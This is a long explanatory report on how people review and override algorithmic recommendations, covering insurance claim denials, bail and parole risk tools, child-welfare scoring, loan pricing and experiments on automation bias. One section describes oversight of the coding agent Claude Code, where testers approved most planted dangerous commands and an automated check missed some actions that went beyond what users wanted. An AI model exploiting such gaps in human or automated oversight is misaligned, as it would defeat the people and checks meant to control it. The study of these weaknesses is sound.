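Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its plans promised. Judge Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He also reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. But a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took or what they read.

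The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. One of the three remaining plaintiffs withdrew that month, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were questioning its staff jointly with lawyers from a similar case in Connecticut. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027.

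The published figures do not include how often Cigna's doctors rejected a proposed refusal, so their override rate is unknown. The evidence of rubber-stamping comes from how little time the doctors had and from former employees' accounts.

### AI agents that ask permission

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent and estimates that there can be dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Reading 200 requests for 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes.

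Most commands are probably safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic tested people with a command they should reject. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

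The testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and programmers may take more care with their own code. In an earlier test, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted.

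Many users had already arranged to skip some or all permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. These users had in effect approved a batch of actions before the agent proposed any of them. The 97 per cent approval rate excludes these actions because the agent never requested permission for them.

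Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied millions of interactions and found that people supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reported. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent, according to Blockchain News, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

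Experienced users may therefore check fewer individual steps and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic cautions that part of the change may come from people adjusting the standard setting to suit themselves. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session.

Since August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

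### Does volume explain the easy response?

Doctors override most alerts and programmers approve most commands, as the explanation predicts. But careful reviewers could do the same if most alerts are insignificant and most commands are safe.

The mistakes are more informative. Most of the sampled overrides in the kidney study were inappropriate, and 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. In both cases, people often chose the easy response when it was wrong. To get comparable evidence about Cigna, someone would have to recheck a random sample of its refusals against patients' medical records.

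Volume seems to explain only part of why reviewers miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of them early in a session, when they had seen few requests. The later fall to 5 per cent is consistent with fatigue. The testers may have missed so many early on because they had learned in earlier work that such requests are usually harmless, or because they didn't care what happened to a test project.

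People also take the harder option when they have a reason to. Doctors changed most prescriptions after the genetic warnings about painkillers. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. A plan is easier to understand than a string of commands, and rejecting it lets the user get something closer to what they wanted.

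Companies sometimes create the high volume their reviewers face. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected the change to produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Until then it had paid these claims without review. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor examining the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna would have lost money by refusing the claims that way. Because PxDx refusals were cheap to sign, Cigna added the test to the list, which gave its doctors thousands more to sign.

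## Whether overrides improve decisions

Someone who overrides a recommendation may have information that the software lacks, or may trust their own judgement too much. To tell which, researchers have to compare what happened after the override with what would have happened if the person had followed the recommendation, but they can observe only the first. The value of a study of overrides depends largely on how it deals with the missing outcome.

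### Bail judges compared with a risk tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there receive a recommendation to release or detain each defendant from a tool that scores the risk of misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested again before trial. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The city's judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct is a fairer measure of their decisions than it would be in most courts.

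A strict judge might see less misconduct than a lenient one by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed from instead releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

The judge had detained some of those low-scoring people, so their behaviour on release is unknown. To estimate it, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate misconduct if a judge released everyone. They did the same for defendants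 below various score limits. Without the near-random rota, they could have said only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool.

An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. At the release rates the judges chose, the misconduct rate among people released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but that figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could easily be about half.

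Of the people judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 per cent would have. If that estimate is right, the people kept in jail were on average safer than those released, but the gap is barely larger than the estimate's standard error.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges might look unskilled only because they care more about violence than about missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. Within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, the share never fell below 74 per cent. They also tested whether the result depended on the trend continuing in a straight line. When they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that, at least 87 per cent still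 did worse.

A 2024 study by Ashesh Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges want. It estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges in another set of bail cases made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts. This is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 90 per cent.

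### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify exactly which judges did better. To study the differences, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the tool from the others. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the tool for the first group and 1.5 points lower for the second.

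The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The groups differed in how they used *private information*, which the person has but the tool does not use. This information is the usual justification for allowing overrides, since a person with just the tool's inputs could improve on its recommendations only by processing those inputs better. In this city, much of the private information was in a report that judges read before each hearing. The report gave the defendant's address and telephone number, details of the charge, and any warning from a pretrial officer, such as one that the defendant had threatened a victim. The tool's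 formula used none of these.

Judges in the weaker group were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning in the report, both of which did predict misconduct. They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, even though the report did not cover what a defendant could afford. Judges in the stronger group more often released people on conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

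Events in other cases also influenced the weaker group. After judges in this group heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger group's rate hardly changed.

These habits explain only part of the gap. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the weaker judges, using the tool's inputs and the contents of the report. The model did 1.0 point worse than the tool, while the judges themselves did 3.5 points worse. Most of their extra errors therefore came from inconsistency, or from reactions to things the researchers could not measure. A model that imitated the stronger judges did no better than the tool, so the source of their advantage is just as hard to trace. If the court had collected a written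 reason for each override, researchers could have searched those reasons for what these judges noticed.

Hiring managers' private information appears to be poor too. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, the researchers compared managers who chose from similar pools of applicants. Managers who overrode the test more often hired people who left sooner, whereas their hires should have stayed longer if the overrides had reflected useful information.

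Frequent overriding was a sign of worse decisions among these managers. For the bail judges, override rates did not show who made better decisions, so a court could not have used them to identify the 10 per cent who did better than the tool.

Pressure to override less may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges soon went back to their earlier habits.

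### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can catch a tool's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's public records. If the tool estimates a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it marks the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without one.

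For more than a year, the software misread some families' records and entered zeros in place of their real history. Most of the resulting score errors were small, but some were large. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did on 11,802 calls that the law did not require them to investigate.

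Nobody visits a family after a worker closes the call, so the actual danger in those homes is unknown. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the corrected score as a substitute because they could calculate it for every call, whatever the worker had decided. For calls that led to an investigation, they also looked at whether the agency then accepted the family for services. The table shows calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

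| Displayed score | Calls that staff sent for investigation | Investigated calls accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low because of the fault | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate when the displayed score understated the risk. Among families whose corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, staff investigated about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right.

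Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They overrode 34 per cent of all the mandatory investigations that the software displayed, and 43 per cent of those that appeared only because of the fault. They were therefore more likely to override when the software was wrong, but they still investigated most of the families affected by this error.

This is strong evidence because the fault meant that two families could have the same displayed score although one had a much more worrying history on file. If staff had relied on the score alone, they would have treated the two families alike, so any difference in treatment must have come from other information. The staff were also professionals handling real calls, and apparently did not know about the fault. Researchers could not ethically have run such an experiment by deliberately adding wrong scores to reports of child abuse.

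But unlike many reviewers, the staff could hear the caller and see the correct history in the records that the software had misread. This made the fault especially easy to catch. If a model has the right data but gives one fact too much weight, nothing in the file will look wrong. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. Some of the overrides of correctly calculated scores may have been mistaken, and the study can't show how many.

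The study also does not establish why the staff did so well. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and workers trained with the score might rely on it more. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that showing the score without an explanation may have helped. An explanation might have exposed the missing history, but it might also have discouraged staff from opening the records themselves.

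### A human review of loans

People may also improve on an algorithm when they have the same information about a case as it does. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, studied LendingClub, an American online lender where an algorithm prices loans. The company randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which allows a person to review the algorithm's decision. The researchers compared borrowers who received a review with borrowers who did not but had identical recorded credit profiles. Because selection was random, a difference in their interest rates should be an effect of the review.

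The reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The increases also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own prediction, so the reviewers had apparently recognised some risk that it had missed. Woo and colleagues conclude that better screening explains the result, not the burden of the higher payments. That burden could itself push borrowers into default, in which case even a baseless increase would predict default.

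Missing outcomes are a problem here too. A borrower who turns down the loan because of the higher rate may have been a good risk, but leaves no repayment record.

*Second Opinions* suggests that reviewers interpret the same information differently from the algorithm, and may also raise rates out of caution when they are unsure of its recommendation or have their own interests to protect. This caution could be expensive for borrowers who would have repaid anyway. Even if the increases fall on riskier borrowers on average, they may still be too high, so the result is better evidence that reviewers can rank borrowers by risk than that they set the right rates.

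### Stricter and more lenient overrides

Whether an override improves a decision also depends on which way the tool tends to err. In the randomised Dane County trial, the tool recommended cash bail more often than judges thought necessary, so most of their overrides replaced cash bail with release on a signature.

In the 1,891 cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often judges made errors. It also did not make them better at identifying people they could safely release against its advice. These results measure the value of the advice, so the researchers had to measure the value of the overrides separately, by comparing the judges with a court that followed every recommendation.

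No judge in the trial followed the tool every time, so some of the outcomes of doing so are unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that the missing outcomes would allow. Even in the best case for the tool, always following it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it, so the judges' overrides prevented a good deal of unnecessary bail. The researchers did not find that the overrides significantly increased the number of dangerous people released, although the estimates for that error are less certain.

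How much this favours the judges depends on how harmful unnecessary bail is. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, judges working alone were clearly preferable to the tool when needless bail does at least 1.63 times as much harm as releasing someone who fails to appear. For new violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better.

This result is much more favourable to judges than the one from the mid-Atlantic city, partly because the two studies used different methods. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the tool at the same release rate, so judges got no credit for correcting a tool that was too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave judges that credit by comparing them with the tool's actual recommendations. A lenient judge who couldn't tell which defendants were riskier could therefore do badly in the first comparison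 and well in the second.

The tools also differed in quality, and it is easier for a judge to improve on a weaker one. The mid-Atlantic scores were good predictors of misconduct among the people judges released. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, according to a summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

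The final report covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Judges responded to the tool. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, judges released 45 per cent on a signature bond when they saw the assessment and 58 per cent when they did not. But the rate of new crime was almost the same in the two groups, at 28 and 27 per cent of cases, and time in jail did not differ significantly.

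Besides the tool's weakness, Danser and colleagues suggest that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that the kind of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrested people. If so, a judge could wrongly override the tool in many cases without visibly affecting crime, though the people arrested might still have had to find the money for bail.

In Georgia, a score from 1 to 10 places each parolee under standard, high or specialised supervision, and the parole officer can choose a higher or lower level. *Striking a Balance*, a draft paper by Assamidanov and Powell (2023), examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers had overridden the recommended level for 26 per cent of them. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether officers more often raised or lowered the level.

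Every parolee was free, so the researchers could check everyone's arrest record for the next three years. They could not observe how the same person would have behaved under a different level of supervision. After adjusting for recorded differences, they found that people whose supervision officers had increased were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again than those whose level was unchanged. Where officers had reduced supervision, there was no clear difference, which would mean the officers had saved effort without adding to crime.

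Assamidanov and Powell interpret this as a benefit of the officers' judgement. They report that parolees were randomly assigned to officers, but each officer chose whose level to change, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They argue that officers would have picked the more dangerous people, which would make the true benefit of closer supervision even larger. But the people the officers picked were slightly older and had more arrests for violence and fewer for drugs and property crime. Such people might be less likely to be arrested again under any supervision. The adjustments account for these recorded differences, but not for what only the officer knew. The result is promising but much weaker evidence than the Dane County trial.

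In Virginia, a tool recommends some offenders for alternatives to prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they concluded that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had used information not reflected in the score to imprison the more dangerous people, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation estimated.

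Virginia's legislature introduced the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison. By that standard, many of the judges' stricter sentences were mistaken overrides. A judge who considered prison a deserved punishment would disagree, and data on reoffending can't show which view is right.

### Unequal overrides

Overrides can also introduce unequal treatment that was not in the recommendations. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the tool varied with an offender's age, marital status, employment and race. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these departures led to longer sentences for Black offenders.

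Kentucky judges must give a reason for departing from the risk tool. Alex Albright found in 2019 that these judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black, and that judges in counties with larger white populations followed the tool more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who summarise these findings, report that both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the tool was introduced. Black defendants probably missed a substantial benefit. Albright later found, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

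The mid-Atlantic study offers some clues to how such gaps arise. In a survey, judges in the weaker group said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race than judges in the stronger group did. The fall in releases after a serious violent case involving someone else was also concentrated among non-white defendants, at 10 percentage points. Judges thus became stricter mainly towards people who resembled their idea of a violent offender.

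Other evidence suggests the opposite. About a third of the judges in the same city had smaller gaps than the tool would have had between release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer. In Dane County, judges who always followed the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail, particularly on non-white defendants, so the judges' lenient overrides probably protected non-white defendants.

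Giving judges the Dane County tool had no significant effect on racial fairness in the final results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed preliminary data, found signs that the tool widened the gap between men and women by making judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores.

In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign of unequal overrides. After the county introduced the tool, staff investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children. Among calls with the highest corrected scores, investigations increased for both groups, slightly more for white children. Neighbourhood poverty made no clear difference either. Other child welfare research suggests that caseworkers' overrides can reduce racial disparities.

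An organisation can't tell which of these patterns it has just by comparing override rates. Among parolees in Georgia, 35 per cent of those whom officers moved to a higher supervision level were white, compared with 43 per cent of those whose level they left unchanged. The difference may reflect bias, but the first group also had more arrests for violence. Override rates can also differ because reviewers are correcting the tool's errors. If it overstates the risk for one group, accurate reviewers will make lenient overrides more often for that group than for others, and equal rates would mean that they had missed some of the errors. A fair test has to compare people from different groups who were equally likely to reoffend or miss court, as Angelova and colleagues did. That again requires an estimate of how people in jail would have behaved if judges had released them.

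## Why reviewers let errors stand, and what helps

Field studies can sometimes show that staff accepted a wrong recommendation, but they seldom show why. In an experiment, researchers can plant the error themselves, so they know the right answer. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as who supposedly made the recommendation, how long people have to check it, or how much work it takes to correct it. Experiments are less realistic, though, because many participants are not professionals and nobody loses a benefit or goes to jail because of their decisions.

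### One wrong mark, two labels

*Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark less readily when they think an AI gave it. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five answers, a list of which were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers also varied whether the 5 was too harsh or too lenient. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw work with one right answer, for which it was 2.

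| The mark of 5 was | Fair mark | Teachers' average distance from the fair mark: "colleague" | Average distance: "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was harsh, teachers ended up about 14 per cent further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it. Adjusting for their subject, region and other characteristics raised the figure to 22 per cent. When the mark was lenient, this belief made no clear difference.

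The label made a difference of two or three tenths of a mark. The table also shows a larger problem that has little to do with AI. The 5 was always three marks too high, and the list made the fair mark easy to work out, but teachers still gave marks well above it, whoever had supposedly given the 5. Some may have had their own reasons, such as not wanting to discourage a weak student with a 2.

### Anchoring

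*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, even if it is a poor guide. It would explain why teachers stayed near the 5 under either label. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring in 28 people who examine tissue samples for a living, including 25 pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

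Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In the 560 assessments with AI help, experts crossed this line to agree with the AI 67 times, changing 29 wrong answers to right and 38 right answers to wrong. By that measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. When they had no time limit, their average error was 11.7 percentage points with the AI and 13.6 without.

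Both results are possible because the experts tended to settle between their own figure and the AI's. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. Suppose that 20 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An expert first estimates 20, sees 40 from the AI and settles on 30. The weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5, and the expert is now on the wrong side of the threshold without having believed the AI's figure. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually brings people closer to the truth, but it will sometimes move a correct estimate across a threshold.

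For half of the images in each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a right answer for a wrong one equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 assessments each. These mistakes were larger with the countdown, when the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. That comparison rests on few cases, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were hurried. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

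No group in this experiment made two rounds of estimates without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cells, and one person may well give different answers two weeks apart. Some of the 67 changes could therefore have happened anyway.

### Saved effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person compared ten figures with the tables in the reports. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. When they rejected a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

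People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors stand, as one would expect if they were saving effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. In signal detection terms, having to type a correction made people more reluctant to override without making them much worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

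That trade may be harmless in a table of emissions, but it would be a bad one in a benefits office, where leaving a wrongful refusal in place can do far more harm than questioning a sound one. Any dissent log in which staff must give reasons only when they disagree, as in Poland's, creates this imbalance. Requiring a comparable effort when they agree should reduce it, though Beck and colleagues did not test that.

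### Belief that the system knows better

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point either seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They did so nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told the adviser was still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

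Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. It probably would be outside the laboratory, since testing usually makes advice more reliable. But in the experiment, the researchers decided at random which advice was right, so the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Reviewers who judge a system by its reputation will be slow to notice its errors when that reputation is good.

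Of the people who checked emissions figures, 1,230 had also answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably let more errors stand and were less accurate overall. But more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. Scepticism improves accuracy when a system is wrong that often, and it could easily reduce accuracy when the system is nearly always right.

Goulas and colleagues also explain their result by what teachers believed. After marking, teachers rated the colleague or AI on qualities such as ability and responsibility. The researchers estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh marks. One of them, Rigissa Megalokonomou, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people see strictness in an AI as competence.

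This explanation is shaky. On average, the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even when the mark was harsh, which can't by itself explain why they deferred to the AI more. They also gave these ratings after the marking, so teachers who had left a mark unchanged may have rated its source more highly to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

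### When errors are rare

Giving way to a system can also be a reasonable bet. Suppose that a reviewer working alone answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, that the system is right 99 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree only when one of them is wrong:

reviewer right, system wrong: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009

reviewer wrong, system right: 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099

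The reviewer is therefore right in 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or about 8 per cent, of disagreements. Someone who knew only these figures would do best to defer to the system every time, which would let all its errors stand. If the system were right only 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer would be right in 69 per cent of disagreements and should usually override. Improving a system can thus make its remaining errors harder to catch, unless the reviewer has evidence about the particular case.

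In a review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Most laboratory studies are badly suited to testing this because their advice is wrong so often. In the experiments with pathologists, emissions figures and aircraft, errors were about as common as good advice. Anthropic's test of coding agents was closer to real work, with a single dangerous command in each session, and most testers approved the command.

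Beck and colleagues tried to change what people expected of the AI. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all incorrect for the other half. There was no clear difference in how the two groups handled the remaining seven. Three examples may be too few to change expectations. The participants also received no feedback, so some may not have realised that the early figures were wrong.

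### Errors the reviewer cannot see

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, report that people were less likely to correct large errors than small ones. They asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict the percentile ranks of American school students in a maths test. The participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and a prediction from a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The study let 184 randomly chosen participants adjust the predictions, while the other 108 had to submit them unchanged.

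The researchers classed a prediction as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the student's real result. Participants adjusted 60 per cent of these and 64 per cent of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. Overall, the changes made the predictions slightly worse. Participants' final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't change anything.

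But participants could not tell which errors were large. They saw the same nine facts that the model used, so a student with an unpromising profile and a brilliant result would mislead them both. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people avoid large corrections, and better evidence that reviewers with no information beyond the model's inputs cannot catch its large errors.

Being able to make adjustments increased people's confidence. They rated it at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the other group, although their predictions were worse. They also chose the model over the human adviser more often. This fits Green's objection that a human check can reassure people without catching errors.

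According to the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, participants were less likely to adjust the model's predictions than a person's. In the paper itself, participants were equally likely to adjust either, but made smaller changes to the model's.

Reviewers also miss errors when they don't know enough about the task. The people who checked emissions figures caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

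### Do experts do better?

There is some evidence that professionals resist bad advice on familiar work, as they should if inexperience were the main problem. Among the pathology staff, those with more years of experience moved less towards the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), people with over 15 years in the field were an estimated 0.18 lower than people with under five, though only two participants had under five years. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when software contradicted it. However, relying less on the AI does not necessarily mean better judgement, since someone who ignores it will also do so when it is right.

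Kahn and colleagues compared the West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same aircraft task. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. Counting only wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

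The researchers suggest that the academy's training in decision-making and AI may explain the gap. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores and for knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education explains the gap.

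Both groups did not switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. The number of trials suggests that these trials included cases where the person already agreed with the advice, so people probably rejected good advice much less often than that.

Experience seems to reduce the influence of a recommendation without removing it. The label affected the Greek teachers even though they were doing a routine part of their job. It most affected younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups are uncertain. A review that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that clinicians abandoned a right judgement for wrong computer advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, and the pathologists' 38 changes out of 560 fall in that range. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising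 Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that even studies of similar tools disagree on whether experts show automation bias.

### Judging before seeing the output

If anchoring is part of the problem, reviewers should do better when they commit to a view before they see the recommendation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. The participants read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI's rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other half took the same steps in reverse order.

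| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, in the case where the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement, in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Response to the AI's wrong rating | 43% | 34% |

The first row shows how much the wrong rating harmed people's own judgement, and the second shows how much a right rating helped. The third row matters most for an office that wants better decisions. Many people who had judged first abandoned a right answer once they saw the wrong rating. They still did slightly better than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

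Of the 150 participants, 125 rejected the AI's wrong rating, but only 58 of them gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", which was between the AI's rating and the one the evidence supported. An office that counted overrides would record 125, even though more than half of them only partly corrected the error.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked 260 people to rate guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer evidence. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI indicated guilt, the average rating was 28 among people who had already seen the AI's rating and 18 among those who had not. Wrong advice still had an effect, but both groups leaned clearly towards innocence.

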